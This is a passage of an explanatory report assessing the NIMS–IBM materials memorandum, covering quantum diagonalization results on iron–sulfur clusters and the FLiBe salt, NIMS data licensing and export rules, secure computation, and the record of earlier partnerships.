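The energies also followed a straight line as the solution improved, and the team extended that line to estimate an exact energy of −327.118 hartree, only 0.12 hartree from the DMRG value. However, an extrapolated energy is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, which is the property that makes SQD results easy to judge.

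### Does the quantum chip contribute anything?

The IBM and RIKEN team had tested this in 2024 by replacing the quantum samples for [4Fe–4S] with random configurations. With the same number of configurations, the quantum samples gave clearly lower energies, so the chip was producing more than noise.

Later work suggests that test was too easy. In one of several studies reviewed in *Machine learning for sample-based quantum diagonalization* (Bonilla Vargas, 2026), Vaquero-Sabater and colleagues put random configurations through SQD's repair step and got about the same accuracy as with quantum samples. The random configurations in the 2024 test already had the right number of electrons, so the repair step, which helped the quantum samples, would presumably have left them unchanged.

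Two other results in the review concern the [4Fe–4S] cluster itself. Belagali and colleagues found a fast classical method for calculating the energy of the type of circuit IBM used. They reproduced the 77-qubit experiment on a laptop in under a minute, and after adjusting the circuit they got a lower energy than the quantum hardware had. A classical program called TrimCI started from random configurations and reached the ground state with about a millionth as many configurations as the quantum run.

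Belagali's method calculates the circuit's energy but doesn't reproduce its samples, and it works only for circuits with one layer of the operation that makes electrons affect one another. Other researchers have proved that some circuits in the same family are hard for classical computers to sample. Deeper circuits might therefore still give quantum computers an advantage, but they need more operations and so better hardware.

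Together, these results are strong evidence that the classical part of SQD contributed more than the quantum part to the published results. They don't rule out that a better quantum chip could contribute more.

### The fusion salt

The calculations that IBM announced in July 2026 are closer to materials research. Das and colleagues, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Cleveland Clinic, IBM and Michigan State University, studied FLiBe, a molten salt of lithium, beryllium and fluorine. A fusion reactor could use it to produce tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that serves as fuel. Engineers need to know how tightly the salt holds the tritium because they have to extract it.

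The team took nine snapshots of a 21-atom cluster from a simulation of the liquid. A whole cluster was too large to solve at once, so they split it into overlapping fragments, each centred on one atom. A classical computer solved the small fragments exactly. A Heron chip used an extended version of SQD to handle the larger ones, which had up to 33 orbitals and needed up to 66 qubits. The team then combined the results from the fragments to calculate the cluster's energy.

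The quantum results, obtained with SQD, gave energy differences between snapshots within 0.7 kcal/mol of an exact solution of the same fragments, and were off by 0.3 kcal/mol on average. This is within chemical accuracy. CCSD, a standard classical method, was off by up to 3.0 kcal/mol on the same fragments.

But splitting up the cluster caused much larger errors. Calculations with and without fragments differed by 12 kcal/mol on average for the energy differences between snapshots, and by 110 kcal/mol for the energy that binds the tritium. The binding energy is what matters for a reactor, and an error that large makes the result useless for predicting how the salt would behave. Das and colleagues say the fragments, rather than the quantum calculations, are the main source of error.

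FLiBe was also an odd choice for showing what a quantum computer can add. By a standard test, none of the nine clusters is strongly correlated, so good classical methods should work on them. Four such methods agreed closely with one another when applied to the whole cluster. The team also used single-layer circuits, the type whose energy Belagali and colleagues can calculate classically.

IBM (2026) was more enthusiastic in its press release, which describes quantum computers as "well-suited" to the chemistry of this salt and quotes the IBM executive Jerry Chow calling the combination of quantum and classical supercomputing "a practical scientific tool". IBM is right that this was the first known calculation of its kind on a quantum computer. But the team checked its accuracy against exact classical solutions of the same fragments, so the experiment couldn't have shown a quantum advantage.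 Das and colleagues argue that exact solutions would be too slow for a large set of snapshots, which is a reasonable case for a faster method, though not necessarily a quantum one.

For NIMS, the fragment problem is probably the more important lesson. A crystal or a liquid has far too many electrons for any current quantum chip, so researchers will almost always have to model a small piece of it, and isolating that piece can introduce more error than the quantum calculation removes.

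### Magnets and superconductors

IBM's quantum work on materials also includes a March 2026 simulation of a magnetic material. Magnets suit quantum computers because, in the simplest models, each atom has a spin that is up, down or a mixture of the two, which a single qubit can represent without any translation into orbitals.

However, SQD looks like a poor method for such models. In *A Critical Assessment of the Sample-Based Quantum Diagonalization*, Gaberle and Jattana (2026) tested it on the Heisenberg model, a standard description of magnets, and the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between sites and repel each other when they share one. They concluded that sampling alone can't keep the classical part of the work manageable as the system grows. According to Bonilla Vargas, they found that the number of configurations needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially even if a perfect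 sampler picks the most important ones first.

This is a more basic problem than repetition, because faster sampling wouldn't solve it. It also makes SQD less promising for materials like NIMS's bismuth superconductor, which is a copper oxide, since physicists often use the Hubbard model to study copper oxides. Gaberle and Jattana suggest replacing raw configurations with better building blocks, which might work but would be a different method.

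### Has a quantum computer beaten the best classical method?

As of September 2026, quantum computers could not yet help materials researchers calculate the energies of molecules. A review by Bonilla Vargas found no reproducible case in which SQD had beaten the leading classical methods on the same orbitals. Bonilla Vargas wrote the review alone, and its own calculations are small and were corrected many times, but its conclusion rests mainly on comparisons published by other groups.

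The Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public list of claimed advantages that anyone can challenge, supports the same conclusion. Its section on ground-state energies listed five problems, including nitrogen and both iron–sulfur clusters, all classified as baselines for future comparisons rather than active claims.

The best candidate is a 49-qubit experiment by William Kirby and colleagues, which reportedly outperformed a certain type of classical program. The problem was artificial, with an answer involving only a small share of the possible configurations, so the result doesn't carry over to real materials. Two of those researchers later helped develop a fast classical method for a narrower version of the problem. This shows how quickly classical methods can improve, though it doesn't refute the claim.

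Classical methods have also advanced on the problems that people hoped to solve with quantum computers. Bonilla Vargas reports that classical methods have reached chemical accuracy on a model of FeMoco, the iron–molybdenum centre of the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers had long treated FeMoco as the standard example of a molecule that would need a quantum computer.

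In November 2026, after the review, IBM announced results with RIKEN and NVIDIA that it described as 79 times more accurate than previous work. That could be a large step forward, but improving on previous work doesn't by itself show an advantage over the best classical method, and the earlier gaps left plenty of room for improvement.

### Where IBM's hardware stands

| Chip | Qubits | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
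| Heron | 133 or 156 | used for the iron–sulfur and fusion calculations |
| Nighthawk | 120 | in use; circuits of up to 7,500 two-qubit operations |
| Nighthawk r3 | 520 | announced in November 2026; designed for 10,000 operations |

IBM announced the Nighthawk r3 processor on 11 November 2026. It plans to connect two of the chips in 2027 into a single system with more than 1,000 qubits, according to Cloud Watch's *IBM Announces Nighthawk r3, a 520-Qubit Next-Generation Quantum Processor* (2026). IBM is building the chip to perform 10,000 operations accurately, but that figure is a target rather than a measured result.

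For chemistry, the limit on operations matters more than the number of qubits. With two qubits per orbital, 520 qubits could in principle represent 260 orbitals. But Das and colleagues found that the number of two-qubit operations grows with the square of the number of orbitals. The [4Fe–4S] circuit needed about 3,590 for 36 orbitals, so a circuit of the same type with 10,000 operations could cover about

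36 × √(10,000 / 3,590) ≈ 60 orbitals

which would take only about 120 of the 520 qubits. This is a rough estimate, and a chip with better connections between its qubits would need fewer operations. Still, most of the extra qubits would be of little use for this kind of calculation unless IBM also reduces the error rate.

Classical computing is also a limit. Shirakawa and colleagues found that ten times as many configurations required 20–25 times as much computing, and they were already using nearly all of Fugaku. They expect better quantum chips to reduce the computing needed, because cleaner samples would contain fewer useless configurations.

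In the longer term, fault-tolerant quantum computers could avoid sampling configurations by using quantum phase estimation, an algorithm that reads the energy directly from the quantum state. For a suitable material, it could reach an accuracy that SQD probably never will. However, it still needs a good starting state and far longer circuits than current chips can run.

### What NIMS and IBM could usefully explore

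The memorandum names no material or method for its quantum work, so NIMS and IBM can choose a problem that would be a fair test. The FLiBe example suggests choosing a material with strongly correlated electrons, so that a quantum computer could improve on conventional methods. The difficult part should also be small, so that separating it from the rest of the material introduces little error. A single magnetic atom in an otherwise ordinary crystal might meet both conditions. NIMS could also choose a case where it has already measured the property being calculated, which would test the whole calculation, including the choice of orbitals and the separation.

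The two sides would also need to agree beforehand on what to compare the quantum samples with. At a minimum, they should run a good classical selection program on the same orbitals and put random configurations through the same repair step. Both take little computing time compared with a day on Fugaku. If the quantum samples do better, NIMS would have a reason to invest more. If they do worse, it could spend on classical calculations and automated laboratories instead, and return to quantum computing when the hardware is better.

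## Who could use the shared data and models, and what have earlier agreements led to?

A quantum test needs only a few of NIMS's measured values, but training a model takes whole databases, so NIMS and IBM would first have to agree on terms. Their release leaves four questions open:

- whether IBM may train models on NIMS's data
- who would own a trained model
- whether Japanese companies could use it
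- which data and models could leave Japan

IBM would probably get its own contract, but NIMS's existing terms of use show what it has been willing to give other users.

### The current terms

NIMS issues one login for all its data services, but each service has its own terms. One service, MatNavi, includes PoLyInfo and Kinzoku. ARIM is a government-backed network of 25 institutions that share laboratory equipment, and NIMS distributes data from their instruments. MDR is NIMS's open repository.

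| Service | Who can use it | Cost | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MatNavi | people with an e-mail address from a registered organisation | free | own use only |
| AtomWork-Adv | people and organisations, including some abroad | ¥50,000–900,000 a year before tax | own use only, limited downloads |
| ARIM data | organisations incorporated in Japan | a fee | named users only, no sharing of the data |
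| MDR | anyone | free | education and research only, plus each dataset's own licence |

The amended *MatNavi Service Terms of Use* (NIMS, 2024) allow companies to use the data for research, product development and manufacturing, but only for themselves. Companies must credit NIMS when they publish results. Since August 2024 they must also report every year on their use of the service, according to NIMS's *Comparative table of the current and amended provisions* (2024).

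Bulk downloading is harder. Under NIMS's *AtomWork-Adv Service Terms of Use* (2018), subscribers may not scrape the website, resell the data or pass them on. A NIMS brochure (2026) lists a download limit of 5,000 entries, about 1.2% of the database's crystal structures. NIMS has since stopped selling and renewing licences because it is replacing the website with an API. Customers have to ask for the API's terms, so outsiders can't tell whether those terms allow machine learning.

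The 2018 terms don't cover machine learning either. They would probably allow a company to train a model on its own downloads for its own research, but IBM would presumably want to offer a model to its customers. Subscribers may publish their research results but may not commercialise the data beyond their own use. Lawyers could disagree about which of these rules applies to selling a trained model, so IBM would need explicit permission.

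### Who would own the model?

The November 2023 version of the ARIM terms lists AI models, and anything made with them, among the "deliverables" that users can create from the data. NIMS claims no rights in deliverables, and users may sell them. But users may not use their rights to obstruct NIMS or the other institutions, for instance by acting as patent trolls.

These terms are generous to companies. A company could train a model on data from publicly funded instruments and sell the model without owing NIMS a share of the income. If NIMS cancelled the contract, the company would have to delete the data, but the deletion clause doesn't cover models. NIMS can demand that a company stop using a model only if the company broke the rules when making it.

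NIMS tells the researchers who supply the data that it will prepare their data for machine learning, so they have some warning of this use. They may still feel differently about a large foreign company training a commercial model on all of it.

The ARIM terms wouldn't settle ownership and use for IBM, because joint research with NIMS requires a separate contract on both. IBM could keep the foundation model it brings, and NIMS could own whatever the two sides add by training on NIMS's data. However, a fine-tuned model is useless without the model it was built on. NIMS would therefore need a lasting licence for the exact version of FM4M they used, or it would have to start from one of the open-source versions. Otherwise IBM could decide whether NIMS could use the additions, even though NIMS owned them.

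### What may leave Japan?

Under the ARIM terms, everyone who uses the data must belong to the Japanese organisation that signed the contract and must normally live in Japan. Foreigners count as residents after six months in the country. Residents whom the export rules class as closely tied to a foreign government need a permit before they can use the data.

IBM Japan could sign such a contract, and staff at its Tokyo laboratory could register as users. But the six IBM researchers who introduced SMI-TED worked in Brazil and California, and the Tokyo staff couldn't show them the data or put it on a server they could reach. IBM would have to train the model in Tokyo or negotiate an exception. The finished model could leave Japan more easily because it counts as a deliverable, although export law would still apply.

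The main law is the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which controls exports of sensitive technology as well as goods. Some heat-resistant alloys and high-strength fibres are on the control lists. The law generally exempts technology that is already public, so data from journals should be easier to send abroad than unpublished results in RDE. NIMS provides for AtomWork-Adv customers abroad, and their disputes with it go to arbitration in Tokyo.

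NIMS also restricts how people use its data. In January 2023, it clarified its ban on uses that the Act regulates, according to the *Notice of Amendment to the MatNavi Service Terms of Use* (2023). That August, it banned using AtomWork-Adv for weapons of mass destruction or any military purpose. NIMS's *MDR Open Data Terms of Use* (2021) includes a similar ban.

A ban like this is hard to apply to a trained model. If IBM trained a model to predict creep in turbine steels, that model would be as useful for a warship as for a power station. NIMS and IBM would have to decide whether IBM's customers must accept the same restriction, and who would check that they comply.

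### A shared core with private models around it

The government proposes to share the expensive common parts and let companies keep the rest private. In the July slides, the Cabinet Office describes a central platform with a foundation model and both experimental and computed data. Each company would fine-tune the shared model on data from its own equipment and processes. It would keep the resulting "edge model" and could use it to compete.

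Companies would also send some of their operating data back to the platform, after software had disguised and standardized it. This data would improve the shared model and the next generation of private models.

The plan relies on companies to contribute as well as pay. Officials note that a member's access might depend on how much it had invested in, or contributed to, data and model development. This would discourage free riding, but it would favour large companies, since a small supplier with a few hundred test results has little to offer. The diagram of the hub also includes overseas participants but does not give the terms for joining.

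Japan already has membership schemes of this kind. AIST opens its materials data platform only to certain classes of member in a consortium it runs (AIST, 2021).

The Cabinet Office gives no figure for the annual fee. If 1,000 companies each paid ¥900,000 a year, the top price for the AtomWork-Adv database, the total would be ¥900 million, less than a tenth of the ¥10 billion in initial public funding. That would help maintain the data but wouldn't pay for many automated laboratories, so the fee would have to be far higher than the price of a database.

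NIMS and IBM haven't announced that their platform would be this shared core. The core would be an obvious place for a jointly trained model, but IBM would then have to let other members fine-tune that model, perhaps with help from IBM's competitors.

### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Companies are more likely to contribute data if nobody else can read it. The government hopes to achieve this with secure computation, which in its simplest form works by splitting numbers.

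Suppose two companies want to add their secret numbers, 12 and 30. The first company randomly splits 12 into 5 and 7, then sends the 5 to server A and the 7 to server B. The second splits 30 into 11 and 19, then sends the 11 to A and the 19 to B.

| | Server A | Server B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First company | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Second company | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Sum | 16 | 26 | 42 |

Each server adds the numbers it has and publishes only the sum. The two sums add up to 42, and neither server receives 12 or 30.

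With this simple way of splitting numbers, if the parts are always positive, anyone who sees server B's 7 can tell that the first company's number is at least 7. Real systems avoid this by making the numbers wrap round, like the hours on a clock. If they wrap at 100, the company could split 12 into 85 and 27, because 85 + 27 = 112, which wraps round to 12. Each part is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the secret number is, so nobody can learn anything about the secret number from one part alone.

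Multiplication takes more work. To multiply 12 by 30, the servers need

(5 + 7) × (11 + 19) = 55 + 95 + 77 + 133 = 360

Server A can calculate 5 × 11 and server B can calculate 7 × 19, but 5 × 19 and 7 × 11 each need a number from both servers. Cryptographers solved this by having the servers exchange disguised numbers, which takes time. Training a neural network involves an enormous number of multiplications, so it is much slower this way. Fitting a simple regression to a few thousand creep results should be practical, but training something the size of FM4M from scratch probably wouldn't be.

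### What secure computation doesn't protect

The operators of servers A and B must not share their parts with each other, because they could then add 5 and 7 and recover the first company's secret. The members of a hub would therefore care a great deal about who ran the servers. NIMS could run one and IBM the other, but a company that competed with one of IBM's customers might prefer a third party.

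The answer can also reveal a secret. Once the first company learns that the total is 42, it can subtract its own 12 to get the other company's 30. More participants make this harder, but a group of them could still combine their numbers to work out someone else's. Secure computation also doesn't check that the numbers are true, so a company could submit false data and still benefit.

A trained model gives away much more than a total, because people can question it repeatedly. The Gaussian process that NIMO uses to choose experiments is an extreme example. Suppose, as before, that it starts by predicting 5 for every recipe, with an uncertainty of 2, and one test then gives exactly 9. For the recipe that the laboratory tested, the correlation is 1, so the new prediction and uncertainty are

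μ = 5 + 1 × (9 − 5) = 9

σ = 2 × √(1 − 1²) = 0

A competitor with access to the model could search for recipes whose predictions have zero uncertainty and learn which ones the company had tested and what it had measured. Secure computation during training would not prevent this.

Neural networks usually reveal less about individual results, but they can memorise unusual ones. They also tend to be more accurate on their training data, which an attacker can use to guess whether that data included a particular record. Federated learning, which Sakurai's team used to combine creep data from eight organisations, has a similar weakness because the numbers each organisation shares can sometimes reveal its data.

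The hub could limit the number of questions, withhold the uncertainties or add random noise during training. Noise gives the strongest guarantee but makes the model less accurate, especially for rare materials, because with enough noise to hide one company's unusual alloy, the model will learn little from that alloy.

Under the ARIM terms, a deliverable normally may not display the original data. If users could prompt a model to reproduce its training records, the model might not count as a deliverable, so its owner could lose the right to sell it.

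### Open or closed data?

The best argument for open data is what people have already done with it. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a public archive that biologists had built up over decades. IBM trained SMI-TED on PubChem and its crystal model on the Materials Project, both open. The Bochum group could connect an agent to Alexandria without asking anyone for a licence. Open data also let outsiders check claims, and a test set open to every laboratory would prevent some of the confusion over SMI-TED's scores.

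Five research institutions in Berlin signed a memorandum in 2026 to make research data accessible across institutions, agree on common standards and develop a shared platform called NOMAD, according to AlphaGalileo's *Five Berlin Research Institutions Join Forces in Data-Driven Materials Research*.

The case for closed data is partly financial. NIMS has to pay specialist editors to maintain PoLyInfo, and if Japan gave all the data away, competitors abroad would get the same benefit without sharing the cost. Companies also have good reasons to keep failed experiments secret, because failures show competitors where a company is looking and save them from repeating its mistakes. Companies would probably never share this data on an open platform, even though models badly need it.

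Companies seem willing to join a closed system if they expect a return, as they have with CuspAI's network. Its members include Samsung, Hyundai, the chip-equipment maker Lam Research and several large Japanese companies, according to IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* (2026). So restricting NIMS's databases can't by itself keep Japanese companies' expertise in Japan.

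How open the data should be depends on the kind of data. Keeping data from published papers closed gives Japan little protection, since competitors can read the same papers. Companies will share unpublished data only if it stays private. The hardest choice is over results from long-running public tests, such as Kinzoku's, because competitors can't easily repeat them. NIMS currently offers Kinzoku free but charges for AtomWork-Adv, whose data comes from published papers. The hub could keep older public measurements open and charge members for trained models, computing and laboratory time.

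### IBM's earlier agreements in Japan

IBM's agreement with the University of Tokyo, announced in December 2019, had the clearest result. IBM promised to install a quantum computer in Japan, and the two sides planned to develop uses for it with industry. The university launched a consortium in July 2020, whose members included Toyota and JSR. A 27-qubit machine began operating in Kawasaki in July 2021, and IBM upgraded it to 127 qubits in 2023.

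This shows that IBM can deliver on a partnership in Japan, but IBM already knew how to build the machine it had promised, and a useful materials model is less certain. Some patience with NIMS and IBM seems reasonable, since even the consortium took seven months to form.

IBM's memorandum with AIST in May 2024 was broader. They promised to work on the next generation of quantum computers, help Japanese companies supply the parts, and develop uses for industry. AIST's announcement included no specific machine, budget or deadline. It is unclear what the memorandum has produced, and any later success would be hard to attribute to it because the promises were not specific.

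The agreement with JSR in November 2025 is closest in subject to the NIMS memorandum. In its announcement, JSR listed four pieces of work from 2023 to 2025, including a graph model of molecules and a database of chemical structures taken from images in patents. These results came before the agreement, from a relationship that had already lasted 25 years. No results are known from the new programme's first year.

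### NIMS with Oak Ridge and Kyoto

NIMS signed a five-year memorandum with Oak Ridge National Laboratory in June 2024. According to Bernard (2024), it was meant to encourage exchanges of staff and information and lead to workshops in both countries. It is unclear how much of this has happened. Such exchanges can be valuable without leaving much public record, and a joint paper might come from researchers who would have worked together anyway.

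NIMS's June 2026 agreement with Kyoto University is more specific. NIMS and the university plan to:

- appoint researchers to posts at both institutions, so that they can start joint projects
- help early-career researchers move between them, partly through fellowships at a NIMS centre for young scientists
- exchange and train technical staff and research managers
- consider a joint graduate programme

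The agreement ends on 31 March 2029 unless both sides renew it. By then, outsiders could count the joint appointments and fellowships and see whether the graduate programme exists. But even this agreement has no published budget or number of posts, and the institutions have promised only to consider the graduate programme. They were already working together through ARIM (Kyoto University, 2026), so some of the cooperation would have continued without the agreement.

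NIMS and IBM could have announced similar measures without revealing anything confidential. They could have named one IBM researcher who would work in Tsukuba, or one database they would prepare for training.

### How much can these cases predict?

The agreements with the University of Tokyo, AIST, JSR and Oak Ridge can't support a forecast, because they differ in subject and three of them are too recent or too vague to judge. Even if they were a random sample of similar agreements and exactly one had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

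They are also a biased sample, because people remember partnerships that produced a large machine and forget those that produced two workshops. NIMS's *Academic collaboration* lists seven announcements of new memoranda between September 2024 and early August 2025. Following up every memorandum NIMS signed over several years would give a much better estimate of how often they lead to a funded project.
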